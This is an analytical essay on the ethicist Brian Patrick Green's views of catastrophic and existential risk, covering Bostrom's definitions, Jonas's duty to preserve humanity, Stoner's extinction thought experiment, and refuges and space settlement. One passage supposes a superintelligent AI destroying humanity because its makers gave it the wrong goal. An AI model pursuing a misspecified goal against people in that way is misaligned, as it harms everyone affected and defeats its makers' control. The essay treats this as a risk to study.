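# Brian Patrick Green on catastrophic and existential risk from new technology

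## Green's work and what he means by existential risk

Brian Patrick Green is a Catholic ethicist who writes about the dangers of powerful technologies, including human extinction. At Santa Clara University in California, he directs the work on technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics and teaches AI ethics and space ethics to graduate engineering students. His work on risk covers nuclear weapons, climate change, synthetic biology (the engineering of new or altered organisms) and artificial intelligence. He treats them as cases of one problem, which is that human power has grown faster than the ability to govern it.

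Green studied genetics at the University of California, Davis, and did laboratory work in molecular biology there, but he told Cosgrave (2018), in *Voices of Santa Clara*, that he did not enjoy it. Unsure what to do next, he joined Jesuit Volunteers International, a Catholic service programme, and taught high school in the Marshall Islands from 2001 to 2003. He then studied ethics at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley. His master's thesis was on the Catholic view of human genetic modification, and his doctorate was on human nature and what happens if technology changes it. Near the end of the doctorate he began teaching ethics to engineers. He has since worked with the Vatican, the World Economic Forum and a range of technology companies, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' profile *Brian Green*.

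### The Marshall Islands

After the Second World War, the United States tested nuclear weapons, including its first hydrogen bombs, in the Marshall Islands, a country of low coral atolls in the central Pacific. In *Risk*, an essay for his university's magazine, Green (2017) writes that the tests vaporized whole islands and exposed people to fallout that caused radiation sickness, birth defects and fatal cancers. He told Charles Camosy in a 2019 interview for the Catholic news site Crux that about a tenth of the country remained seriously contaminated.

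The second, slower disaster is sea-level rise. The land averages less than six feet above the sea, and high waves now flood it regularly. Green expects rising water to make many of the islands uninhabitable within a few decades. The American military also still tests missiles at Kwajalein Atoll. Green watched dummy warheads glow white as they re-entered the atmosphere, and the roar of interceptor rockets sometimes stopped his lessons. In a 2026 interview with Mark Labberton, host of the podcast *Conversing*, he recalled that almost all his students had some family history with radiation or another effect of modern technology.

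Green told Camosy that the general lesson sank in later, during his doctoral studies, when he came to see both disasters as cases of people turning scientific knowledge into weapons, on purpose with the bomb and by accident with greenhouse gases. He likes to quote C. S. Lewis's remark that man's power over nature is really a power some men exercise over others, and in the islands he had lived among people subject to that power.

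Catastrophic risk became a regular subject of his writing in 2014. The main texts, in date order, are these:

- *Are science, technology, and engineering now the most important subjects for ethics?* (2014), a conference paper that answers yes, because these fields have so enlarged human power.
- *Little Prevention, Less Cure* (2014), a workshop paper on synthetic biology and extinction.
- *Pope Francis, the Encyclical Laudato Si, Ethics, and Existential Risk* (2015), a commentary on an encyclical, which is a formal teaching letter from a pope.
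- *Emerging Technologies, Catastrophic Risk, and Ethics* (2016), a conference paper with three strategies for reducing the danger.
- *Risk* (2017), the magazine essay, which has his definitions.
- *The Catholic Church and Technological Progress* (2017), a journal article on the Church's past and future dealings with technology.
- A 2019 article on why humanity's survival should come first in ethics.
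- *Ethics Is More Important than Technology* (2020), a talk from the previous year on what AI developers owe everyone else.
- *Space Ethics* (2021), which the philosopher Tony Milligan (2024) describes as a course textbook, an overview with no single line of argument.
- *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future* (2024), an essay on AI that appeals to natural law, the view, developed by the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, that reason can find basic moral principles in human nature without revelation.

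### Two definitions of existential risk

Green's 2017 essay distinguishes global catastrophic risks, which "threaten to devastate large areas of Earth's surface", from existential risks, which threaten humanity with extinction. He counts at least ten natural sources of global catastrophe today and expects at least ten human-made ones in the near future. He names four natural sources (asteroid impacts, pandemics, supervolcanoes and loss of oxygen in the oceans) and four human-made ones (nuclear weapons, climate change, bioweapons and artificial intelligence). His phrase about Earth's surface has to be read loosely, since a pandemic can kill enormous numbers of people without damaging the land.

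Green lists ten natural risks and ten technological ones, but he calls humanity perhaps the gravest threat to its own existence. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives a reason to weight the technological risks more heavily. Humans have survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be surprising if one of these wiped out humanity in the next hundred. Humans have no comparable record of surviving engineered viruses or machine intelligence.

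Scholars respond to these dangers in two ways, which Green calls by their standard names, mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation makes a disaster less likely or less severe before it happens, and adaptation prepares people to withstand it and recover. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Brian Green*, he describes his interest in refuges, an extreme form of adaptation. These are settlements on Earth or off it that would keep some people alive through a global catastrophe.

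Bostrom uses "existential risk" more broadly than Green. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) includes any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so extinction is only one of the possibilities. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom adds three more: humanity might survive but never reach the highest level of technology it could, might reach that level in a badly and incurably flawed way, or might reach it without such flaws but be ruined later.

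This wider sense appears in the literature of two related schools of thought, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many of its members already give money to reduce existential risk, as Riedener notes in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill summarizes the case for it by saying that future people matter, that there could be very many of them, and that we can improve their lives. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* (Law, Syropoulos and Earp, 2024) quotes him alongside the critic Émile Torres, who thinks longtermism may be the most dangerous secular belief system in the world.

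The two definitions also differ over what has to survive. Green refers to humanity, while Bostrom means intelligent life that began on Earth, whether or not it still belongs to our species. Bostrom suggests that permanently losing the chance to transform human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. Green told Camosy nearly the opposite, listing human nature among the things that biotechnology now puts at risk. They disagree about what a good future would contain, and a definition that mentions "potential" cannot avoid that disagreement. Extinction is easier to agree on, because people with quite different hopes for the species can still tell whether it has died out.

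### Three test cases

How much does the choice of definition matter? Three cases help to answer that. The verdicts on Green's side are inferences from his wording.

Green counts a nuclear war that kills most people but not all as a global catastrophe, which becomes existential only so far as the survivors might die out too. For Bostrom, even such an appalling war would be existential only if civilization never recovered. He thinks rebuilding is the natural expectation, so anyone who predicts permanent collapse needs to explain what would prevent recovery. The 2002 paper suggests one possible reason, which is that earlier generations might have used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easy to reach.

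Bostrom also quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit saw a much larger gap between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys all the later history that people might have had. Green's definition of existential risk includes the second war but not the first.

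Green's and Bostrom's definitions differ more sharply on a permanent worldwide tyranny. Suppose a regime takes over the world, makes itself impossible to overthrow, and keeps its subjects alive but miserable. Humanity has not gone extinct and no large area lies in ruins, so the case falls outside both of Green's categories. Bostrom counts it as existential because it is permanent. His 2002 paper classes a stable repressive world government as existential, but a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years as "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover from it.

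Green takes the danger of tyranny seriously. In *Ethics Is More Important than Technology*, he describes a conversation with AI researchers about whether to release a program that reads as well as a clever high school student. He objected that a government could use it to monitor everyone's communications and build a totalitarian surveillance state. They replied that misuse abroad was beyond their control. Green comments that this is how free civilization dies, but his 2017 vocabulary has no category for this danger.

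The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats this kind of gap as a reason to define the term to cover more than extinction. Her examples include a lasting totalitarian takeover and a war that leaves a small population permanently at subsistence level. She has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for events that do not end anyone's existence, but thinks the wider idea needs a definition whatever people call it. She also points out a practical drawback. Someone living just after a global takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, and so, on some versions of the definition, could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened.

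A last example is the loss of the Marshall Islands to the sea. The islands are far too small to count as a large area of the Earth's surface, so their loss would be neither a global catastrophe nor an existential one in Green's sense, although he lists climate change, which would cause it, as a global risk. Under Bostrom's 2002 scheme, the loss could count as "local" and "terminal", a category that includes the annihilation of a single people. A magazine caption printed with Green's essay says the country faces an "existential threat", which is true in the everyday sense of the phrase but not in Green's or Bostrom's.

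The case that brought Green to the subject therefore falls below the threshold of his own definitions. It is still consistent with them, since he presents the islands as an early, local instance of what could happen on a larger scale. But it shows that he is concerned about both the size of the possible loss and an injustice that scale can't measure, done to people who, as he told Labberton, did not ask for any of this.

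### Weakness, power and restraint

Green tells his students in every course that weakness limited what human beings could do in the past, but now that they are powerful, their own good judgment has to limit them. He was already repeating this in class when he wrote about Pope Francis in 2015. In later versions, he says that weakness constrained people involuntarily and that ethics must constrain them voluntarily.

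Green reasons that new technology makes new actions possible, and that deciding whether to take them is a matter of ethics. One example in *What is Technology Ethics?* is brain death. Doctors once had no need to define it, because a patient whose brain had stopped working would soon die anyway. Once machines could keep the patient's blood circulating and lungs working, doctors had to decide whether such a patient was still alive. Nuclear weapons similarly created a need, on a larger scale, for a policy to avoid a war that could destroy civilization.

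This is hard to fault as history. Bostrom likewise thinks that, apart from asteroids and comets, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. The second half of the line is less secure, because judgment restrains only the people who have it, whereas weakness restrained everyone. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom imagines a cheap, easily made technology that causes enormous destruction and has no defence. In a large enough population somebody would use it, however wise the rest might be. Nuclear weapons escaped this pattern partly because the material they require is rare and expensive to make, so weakness still provides some of the restraint.

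Green has to answer that "ethics" means more than private conscience, and he does use the word that way. He writes that people can govern technology through laws, regulations and other agreements, and he tells AI researchers that outside regulators must restrain them if they will not restrain themselves. This broader meaning makes the slogan easier to defend, but it also means relying mostly on institutions rather than individual virtue.

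### Why the problem is moral and political first

The 2017 essay reaches the same conclusion. Green observes that no one set out to make humanity a danger to itself. People developed fossil fuels and nuclear energy for good purposes, even if they sometimes used them in war, and the danger came from a long series of choices. He sees value in technical remedies. Renewable energy can replace coal and oil, and plants can draw carbon out of the air for people to bury. He cites *terra preta*, the dark soil of the Amazon, as evidence that people long ago worked charcoal into the ground, where it keeps carbon out of the air for thousands of years.

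The remedies leave open who will pay for them and whom they will protect. Green takes the San Francisco Bay Area as an example. A dam across the Golden Gate would cost tens of billions of dollars, and building hundreds of miles of levees or abandoning property to the sea would also be expensive. Engineers can estimate the cost of each option, but they cannot say which loss a community ought to accept. Even with a technology as old as the seawall, deciding whom to protect is political. In the Marshall Islands, Americans raise the seawall at their base on Kwajalein while the country around it floods.

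He applies the same thought to AI, which he expects both to create risks and to help people assess them. He calls the hope that runaway growth in machine intelligence will fix everything "mere mythology". He thinks it matters more that people change their own behaviour and cooperate politically on the scale of the threat. When the White House announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he saw a larger role for lower levels of government, companies and civil society. He also sees a role for religions, and cites the papal teaching that the Church must protect humanity from self-destruction.

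Green cites a historical precedent for moral limits on technology. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a gathering of Church leaders, tried to ban the use of the crossbow against fellow Christians. Green admits that the ban failed, but he sees the modern treaties restricting chemical and biological weapons and blinding lasers as its descendants. The precedent supports the view that people can keep the idea of forbidding a weapon alive for centuries and write it into law, but it gives much less reason to expect that a prohibition will work in time.

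The argument is strongest for climate change, where many of the tools exist but there is too little will to use them. AI is a harder case. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that destroys humanity because its makers mistakenly gave it the wrong goal. Even conscientious makers under a sound government could make this mistake, because good intentions do not supply the technical solution they would need. A defender of Green could fairly reply that somebody chose to build the machine before anyone had that solution, so the moral decision came earlier, when people decided whether to build it at all.

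## Why Green puts human survival first

Whether to build a dangerous technology depends on how much human survival matters compared with everything the technology might bring. Green puts survival first, partly for religious reasons, but he also offers three arguments meant for readers of any belief or none. He weighs finite benefits against an infinite loss, borrows an argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas, and argues that people who reject survival contradict themselves. The arguments differ a good deal in quality, and a reader can accept one without the others.

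### Finite benefits against an infinite loss

In his 2016 paper on emerging technologies, Green writes that many of them promise "great, but finite, benefits" while putting humanity at risk of extinction, which he counts as "an infinite loss". He concludes that people should develop them with great care. The argument has three premises:

1. The benefits of a risky technology, however large, are finite.
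2. The technology has some chance of causing human extinction.
3. Extinction is an infinite loss.

The standard way to make a decision from premises like these is to compare expected values, multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability. If a technology brings a benefit of 100 and extinction would be a loss of 1,000,000 in the same units, the decision depends on the probability of extinction.

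| Chance of extinction | Expected loss if extinction costs 1,000,000 | Verdict, given a benefit of 100 | Expected loss if extinction is infinite | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Reject | Infinite | Reject |
| 0.01% | 100 | Break even | Infinite | Reject |
| 0.001% | 10 | Accept | Infinite | Reject |

If extinction is an infinite loss, any chance of it above zero gives an infinite expected loss, so the argument rules out every technology that carries any risk of extinction. That conclusion is much stronger than Green's, since he asks for care, not prohibition. The argument also gives no way to rank risks, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction comes out as bad as a one-in-a-billion chance. Anyone trying to reduce risk with limited money needs to know which to tackle first.

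Treating extinction as an infinite loss creates another difficulty when going without a technology is also dangerous. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes a choice between using a technology that risks catastrophe and living a worse life without it. If a worse life is the only drawback of abstaining, an infinite loss from extinction makes abstaining the better choice. But suppose a technology has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and abstaining leaves a 2% chance of extinction from something the technology would have prevented. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000,000, the expected loss is 10,000 from building the technology and 20,000 from abstaining, so building it is safer. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, both expected losses are infinite, and the calculation can't show which choice is safer.

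Green's own writing includes cases where either developing a technology or holding it back could threaten survival. In a February 2016 talk on space exploration, he said that humanity cannot keep living sustainably on Earth without dramatic technological progress. His 2017 essay allows that AI might help people evaluate and deal with their risks. His 2024 essay notes that some people want to slow AI development and others want to speed it up, both for the sake of survival, and says it is unclear who is right. An argument that treats every nonzero risk alike cannot help him decide, because both choices carry some risk.

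Green's 2016 talk partly answers the question of why the loss from human extinction should be considered infinite. If everyone died, he says, all human effort throughout history could be for nothing, whereas even a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would not have that result if a settlement survived elsewhere. This is a reason to think extinction would be an enormous loss, but not an infinite one. Humanity has existed for a finite time and accomplished a finite amount, and much of what people did was worthwhile to them when they did it, whatever happens later. Humanity will also presumably die out at some point. If so, the loss from a technology that kills everyone is the stretch of human history it cuts off, which could be immensely long but would still be finite.

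A defender could drop the appeal to infinity and still put human survival first. People would then choose whichever option has the lowest overall chance of extinction, and consider other benefits only to break ties. Under this rule, a 1% chance of extinction is better than a 2% chance, and the danger of abstaining from a technology counts too. The rule also fits Green's remark about the safety of space travel, that risk "can only be relative". But it is still very demanding, because it would require people to give up a cure for malaria if that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a billion.

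Green does not treat actual spending decisions that way. In the same talk, he takes seriously the complaint that money spent on space could go to food, clean water and health care for the poor, and he calls the tradeoff between present and future needs a genuine ethical debate. A very large finite loss fits his conclusions better. In the example above, it rules out the technology at any risk greater than one in ten thousand, which is strict enough to justify great care.

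### Jonas and the foothold of morality

Green's second argument rests on a moral principle rather than on numbers. In the February 2016 talk, he credits Jonas with the view that the only real categorical imperative, Immanuel Kant's term for a command that binds unconditionally, is that humankind must exist. Without people there is no morality, so, Green says, "if we are to act morally, we must first exist". He thinks Jonas is right and calls this imperative the highest moral principle.

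The "must" in "we must first exist" expresses necessity, not duty. Nobody can act morally without existing, but a precondition of acting well need not be a duty, let alone the highest one. For example, nobody can keep a promise without having made one, yet people have no duty to make promises so that there will be promises to keep. Green draws this distinction himself in *Space Ethics*. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, quotes him as saying that ethics studies "should and ought", while "must" has to do with necessity.

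The gap would close with a further premise, that the existence of beings capable of morality is good enough that people ought to preserve it. Jonas saw that he needed a premise like this. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argues that earlier ethics could take the presence of human beings for granted, but that people now have a duty to preserve it because modern technology lets them destroy "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". His new imperative requires people to act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He addresses it to public policy more than to private conduct, and says that its ultimate grounding "can only be metaphysical". Near the end of the essay he admits that he is stuck, because modern science has eroded the foundations from which such a norm could be derived.

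Jonas tried to supply the grounding in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) and in later work. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) reconstructs his reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. The capacity for value is itself valuable, so a world in which things can be good or bad is better than nothing at all.
2. Living things are good in themselves. Because they are vulnerable and strive to stay alive, they have a claim on anyone with power over them. A newborn baby is the clearest case.
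3. Only human beings can recognize such a claim and put it ahead of their own interests, so only they can be responsible.
4. Responsibility can therefore exist only if humans do, and the first thing responsible beings must look after is that there continue to be responsible beings.

Jonas says the duty is owed to "the Idea of Man", not to particular future people, who do not exist yet and have no say. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* identifies two weaknesses in his argument. It relies on an intuition about newborns that some people might not share, and it assumes without explanation that no living thing other than humans can be responsible.

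The first weakness is less damaging than it looks, because most moral arguments rest on some intuition, and the intuition that a helpless baby has a claim on the adults around it is about as secure as any. The larger gap is between that claim and a duty to ensure that more people come into existence, since a generation that is never born cannot suffer from neglect as a baby can. Jonas fills this gap by appealing to the value of responsibility itself. Someone who shares that value has a reason to want humanity to continue, but that reason need not outrank every other, just as a hospital's need to stay open in order to treat patients does not justify defrauding them.

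The assumption that only humans are moral agents matters more for Green. He qualifies it, calling humanity the only ethically aware creature "that we know of". In the 2016 talk he says that if intelligent life evolves easily, it is puzzling that nobody has found any, and he wonders whether other species are all dead. If other moral agents exist, morality would outlast humans. Some animals may also be capable of morality to some degree. The argument is therefore a reason to protect any being that can act morally, rather than humans in particular. Green asks in 2024 how people might make AI "that shows love of God and neighbor". If a machine could really love in this way, and not just act as though it did, then by Jonas's reasoning there would still be morality in the universe after the last human died. Green can reply that nobody knows of such a being today, and that it would be reckless to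 risk the only known moral agents in the hope that there will be others. That reply is sound, but it makes human survival a precaution under uncertainty, whereas he had called it the highest moral principle.

### The 2019 article and the debate around it

Green turned the argument from Jonas into an article for the journal *Futures* in 2019. Its title says that "Self-preservation should be humankind's first ethical priority" and that people therefore need to settle space quickly. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why we Should Terraform the Galaxy*, Green argues that there is no morality without human beings, so the most fundamental obligation is to avoid extinction. Since settling other worlds makes extinction less likely, he concludes that people are morally required to do it. Green calls the opposing view, that humanity is heading for a deserved extinction and should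 leave other worlds alone, a "necrotic ideology".

The article appeared in a special issue on space colonies edited by the philosophers Kelly Smith and Keith Abney. According to Clemson University, it grew out of an email argument among members of a learned society for astrobiology and a heated panel at the society's 2018 conference. In *The Great Colonization Debate* (2019), Smith, Abney, Green and other colleagues discussed one another's ideas in the style of an informal debate. Two of its six questions bear directly on Green's first step: whether there is a moral duty to preserve humanity through colonization, and whether any such duty depends on humanity behaving well.

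Many of the critics in the issue attacked the second step. The neuroscientist Lori Marino argued that humanity is not prepared to colonize Mars, and the communications expert Linda Billings argued that colonizing other planets is a bad idea. Someone could agree with both of them and still think that avoiding extinction is the first duty. The philosopher Adam Potthast attacked the first step in an essay against saving "mere humanity". The anthropologist John Traphagan asked in his title which humanity colonization would save. Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, has since defended space advocates who use "we" to mean the whole species, which he regards as a scientific reality and not a rhetorical trick. The species is real, but that doesn't settle whether a few thousand settlers would preserve what people value about it.

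Bare survival, the goal Potthast criticizes, is a weak point for Green. If survival in any form comes first, people would have a duty to prolong the species even in conditions that nobody would want to be born into. Jonas's phrase "genuine human life" gives Green some protection from this objection, and arguably a reason to condemn permanent tyranny, which his definitions of risk leave out. But Jonas also says that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness persistently outweighs happiness, and even if immorality outweighs morality. Fanciullo objects that all views that add a special value for humanity's existence to the value of future people's welfare inevitably run into conflicts involving the added value. One such conflict would arise if humanity survived in misery, and Green would have to say which value he puts first.

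### Does rejecting survival contradict itself?

In his third argument, Green attempts a proof, which he gives in two forms. The one in *Space Ethics* is about people he calls eco-nihilists, a label Smith also used in the special issue, according to Reason's *Terraform the Galaxy* (2022). They believe that humanity is destructive and should therefore stay on Earth to contain the damage, or even that it deserves to go extinct. In the extreme version of this view, Green says, they want to destroy the only known ethically aware creature because they think it is evil. He calls this "an ethical argument for removing ethics from the universe" and concludes that it contradicts its own basis.

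The 2024 version is about reason more generally. Green lists five values that he also finds in Aquinas: survival, sustainability, sociality, education and truth-seeking. He says each can be proved by *reductio ad absurdum*, which means showing that denying it leads to absurdity. Reasoning requires living people, a society and a concern for truth, so anyone who argues against these values is attacking what their own argument depends on. He insists this is "secular philosophy, not theology".

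Both versions confuse what a person needs in order to argue with what the argument recommends. Members of a club need it to exist while they vote to disband it, but their motion does not contradict itself, because it concerns what happens after the vote. Similarly, someone who says "nobody is alive" refutes the claim by making it, but the claim "it would be better if nobody were alive in 2300" may be badly wrong without being inconsistent.

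Jonas agrees with the critics here, which is awkward for Green because he follows Jonas on the duty to survive. Decades earlier, Jonas had denied that logic could establish that duty. Kant's test for a principle of action is whether everyone could act on it without contradiction. Jonas points out that the test presupposes a community of agents and cannot show that the community ought to continue. He writes that there is "no self-contradiction" in the thought that humanity might come to an end, or in sacrificing the existence of later people for happiness now. He therefore thought the duty to continue needed a metaphysical foundation.

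### Bea on Planet Claire

The most developed published objection is the philosopher Ian Stoner's *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*. Stoner starts from what he calls the standard moral argument for colonizing Mars: people should make the human species last as long as possible, colonizing Mars would probably do that, and therefore they should colonize Mars. He thinks the first premise has wrongly gone unchallenged in most of the debate, and he quotes the passage from *Space Ethics* as an example of how defenders of the premise dismiss anyone who doubts it.

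He replies with a story about an explorer called Bea Schaeffer-Wulf, who crashes on a distant planet, Claire, with her engines and communications equipment beyond repair. The planet is full of life, including a community of gentle, intelligent creatures that look rather like rock lobsters. They show her their sand paintings, let her play with their young and tend her wounds. They have no concept of obligation, because they have never needed one, so Bea is the only moral agent on the planet. After some years she discovers that her brain waves are poisoning nearly everything that lives there. If she stays alive, thousands of species, including the Rock Lobsters, will be extinct within a decade. If she dies, they will recover. She tries every technical solution, but none works, so she stops eating and dies.

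Stoner draws two conclusions, one much weaker than the other. The weaker one is that preferring human extinction sooner rather than later is not incoherent and need not come from hatred of humanity. Bea gives up her life for things she values, and he sees no more contradiction in that than in a soldier falling on a grenade to save friends. He imagines Green objecting that Bea ends only her own life, since moral agents remain on Earth. But Bea has no way of knowing whether anyone on Earth is still alive, and Stoner does not think this uncertainty should change her decision.

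The original story has a gap, because Bea is alone and cannot continue the species, so she gives up only the rest of her own life. One of Stoner's variants fixes this. Bea's own brain waves are harmless, but she has frozen embryos that she could carry, and the brain waves of a fetus would wipe out the Rock Lobsters. If she also knows that everyone on Earth is dead and still chooses to spare the Rock Lobsters, she knowingly chooses human extinction. Some readers will think she chooses wrongly, but it is very hard to find the contradiction in her choice.

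The modest thesis therefore succeeds, and Green's 2024 proof fails. Two replies can be reconstructed for him. First, he could say that his charge in *Space Ethics* applied only to people who condemn humanity as evil, which Bea does not do. That is a fair reading of the passage, but condemning humanity adds no contradiction either. Someone who hates cruelty can consistently prefer a world without cruel beings, even if nobody is left to approve of it. The better reply is that people who reason together treat truth and moral understanding as worth pursuing, and it would be odd for them not to care at all whether anyone goes on pursuing them. This is not a proof, but it gives most people a real reason to want humanity to survive. Other reasons can outweigh it, as they do for Bea.

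Green writes in 2024 that people should be free to argue against humanity's survival, but that society may limit "associated actions". He can keep this practical conclusion without the proof, because almost any action that would hasten extinction would also kill or gravely endanger people who have not agreed to it. That is enough to justify stopping it.

### Should people prefer extinction?

Stoner's ambitious thesis is that present-day humans are in Bea's position and should choose as she did. People have already destroyed ecosystems and countless species, and they expect to destroy more. Like Bea, they act without malice and value what they are harming. Stoner proposes that people stop having children, which he thinks makes the case stronger than Bea's because nobody has to die.

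Green anticipates several objections. One is that humans could learn to live lightly on the Earth. He replies that they seem to have driven large animals extinct wherever they arrived, long before capitalism or agriculture. If humans can change but won't, he argues, they have a duty either to change or to die out, and may not carry on as before while hoping to improve someday. Another objection is that only some communities do the damage. He replies that many low-impact communities are merely poor, and that nearly everyone takes part in the global economy. He regards the difficulty of getting everyone to agree as a practical problem that doesn't change what they ought to do. To those who find the Rock Lobsters too lovable to be a fair comparison, he points out that he borrowed their traits from real animals such as elephants, pigs and octopuses.

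This argument is much weaker than the one for the modest thesis. Bea knows that her presence will destroy nearly all complex life on Claire and that she has tried everything else, but humans know neither thing about themselves. Stoner admits that people can sometimes reduce the harm they do to a particular population or piece of land, but argues that they can't do so systematically because they haven't yet. He falls back on the claim that humans must change or die out, which doesn't support preferring extinction either. Green, who has called for a revolution in human behaviour since 2017, could accept that claim and choose change.

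The two cases also differ in what humans would lose. Bea sacrifices one life, or in the variant the children she might have had. The ambitious thesis would require billions of people to give up having children, and there would be no later generations. Stoner grants that this would be a tragic loss of many distinctively human values but says the environmental damage outweighs it, without showing how he compares the two. The need for universal agreement is a moral problem as well as a practical one, because some people would refuse, and stopping them from having children would take coercion on a scale that is itself a grave wrong.

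Green's own writing suggests another answer, that humans can help other living things in ways Bea could not help the Rock Lobsters. In the 2016 talk, Green says that if microbes live on Mars, people should help them by warming the planet and freeing its water, because Mars is dying and will not recover by itself in time. According to Clemson University, some contributors to the 2019 debate made a similar point about Earth, that colonies might save other species as well as our own from a final disaster.

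But the Mars passage also shows how much Green's view differs from Bea's. He accepts that settlers would almost certainly contaminate the planet and hopes that Martian and Earthly life could coexist, but he would still have humans settle Mars if it had life of its own. He is weighing known human beings against microbes that may not exist, and he does not say what he would do if Martians could make art.

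## Green's strategies for reducing risk, applied to synthetic biology and AI

In his 2016 conference paper on emerging technologies, Green proposes three strategies for reducing the danger. The first is to confine research and development on risky technologies to professionals in science, technology and engineering. The second is to direct development towards good uses and away from risky ones. The third is to prepare for disaster response and recovery, which he calls "defensive adaptation".

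Together, the strategies can reduce risk more than any one alone. If confinement stopped nine in ten dangerous projects, and steering stopped nine in ten of the rest, only one in a hundred would get through. But that figure holds only if the two strategies fail independently. A government weapons programme employs trained professionals and has chosen the harmful use on purpose, so it can defeat both, leaving only preparation.

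Green gives professional societies key roles in reducing these risks. He presented the paper at a symposium of one such society, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. These societies can write codes of ethics, train their members, set technical standards and expel people who break the rules. Expulsion often has little effect on a member's career, though. Unlike doctors, most programmers don't need a licence to work, and a biologist can leave a learned society and keep the same laboratory job. Societies can influence what conscientious professionals regard as normal, but they have much less influence over anyone else.

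### The crossbow ban and later treaties

Green wrote in 2017 that the Church has long tried to steer technology by limiting "life-harming" technologies and promoting "life-giving" ones. His example of the crossbow is a useful test of steering because the ban failed. The council of 1139 forbade using the weapon against fellow Christians, but did not try to abolish it. The council could threaten offenders with excommunication, but a ruler who obeyed would have been at a disadvantage against one who didn't, and nobody could inspect every army.

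Green groups a newer campaign against autonomous weapons with the treaties he sees as descendants of the crossbow ban. The 1995 treaty on blinding lasers is the most encouraging of these. Governments agreed to it before any major army depended on such weapons, so they gave up little. Crossbows, by contrast, were already useful and widespread when the Church tried to restrict them.

The record on biological weapons is worse. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans them, but kept making them in secret. Baum and Wilson (2013) note in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering* that Soviet scientists tried to engineer a highly virulent form of anthrax that antibiotics could not treat. Like the 1139 ban on crossbows, the convention had no inspectors who might have caught violators.

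Steering therefore seems to work best when people start early, pick a narrow use and can check whether others comply. AI and synthetic biology meet the first two conditions poorly, because both are already valuable to almost everyone and have countless uses. Preventing extinction also requires much fuller compliance, since one laboratory that breaks a ban could still release a pathogen that kills everyone. A ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, would spare most of the soldiers who would otherwise have lost their sight, even if one army in ten ignored it.

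### Refuges and space settlement

If steering and confinement fail, some people might still survive in a refuge. Green's Future of Life Institute profile lists creating refuges as one of four paths in his work on AI safety, and he has said most about refuges beyond Earth. In *Remarks by Brian Green*, from February 2016, he argued that people have spent decades trying to reduce the risks on Earth and the risks are still getting worse. He said a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere would be "the ultimate insurance policy" and concluded that humans should settle Mars.

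Green also thinks people should hurry to spread into space. Collisions between satellites could fill Earth's orbit with so much debris that rockets could no longer get through safely, a problem known as the Kessler syndrome. Some other disaster could leave people unable to build rockets. The apparent absence of other civilizations also worries him because it may mean that something stops intelligent species from spreading through space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, people may not have long to get past it.

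Baum and Wilson also want humans to settle space eventually, but they see no rush. They estimate that life on Earth has about five billion years left, so the urgent task is to prevent a catastrophe that would stop later generations from going. Resolving the disagreement requires knowing how likely people are to lose access to space for good soon, and how much safety the same money would buy on Earth. Green gives reasons to worry about losing access, but he estimates neither quantity. His case also depends on the colony being "self-sustaining". A colony that still needed spare parts and medicines from Earth would die soon after Earth did, so even decades of spending might provide no protection until the colony could make everything it needed.

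Green acknowledges the drawbacks of going to space. Launches cost thousands of dollars per pound when he gave the talk. People have died in space exploration, and he expects more deaths. Settlers would face radiation and low gravity, and would rely on machines for air, water and food. Explorers might bring home organisms that harm life on Earth, so he wants thorough tests and quarantine for anyone who returns. He also raises the possibility of war in space if nobody regulates such powerful technology. On Mars he would start with enclosed, tent-like habitats, which would be cheaper and easier to undo than transforming the whole planet.

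He replies to the complaint that the money should go to the poor by arguing that money cut from space programmes does not in practice reach them. He adds that space research helped to develop solar panels, which now bring electricity to poor and remote places. This is a good argument for research in general, but it doesn't show that a settlement is worth its price, because people could have paid for solar panel research directly.

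A refuge on Mars would also protect against some dangers much better than others. An asteroid impact or a nuclear winter on Earth would leave it untouched. Symptoms of an infection might appear during the months-long voyage. Distance would offer little protection from AI, which Green includes among the human-made hazards he lists in the talk. Settlers would depend on computers for breathable air, and software can reach Mars by radio in minutes.

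### Synthetic biology

The title of Green's 2014 workshop paper on synthetic biology, *Little Prevention, Less Cure*, suggests doubts about mitigation and even stronger doubts about recovery. Green wrote in 2017 that students in his engineering classes discuss bioterrorism, biodefence and the "democratization of biotechnology". Confinement has to work against this democratization, which spreads the tools of biotechnology to many more people.

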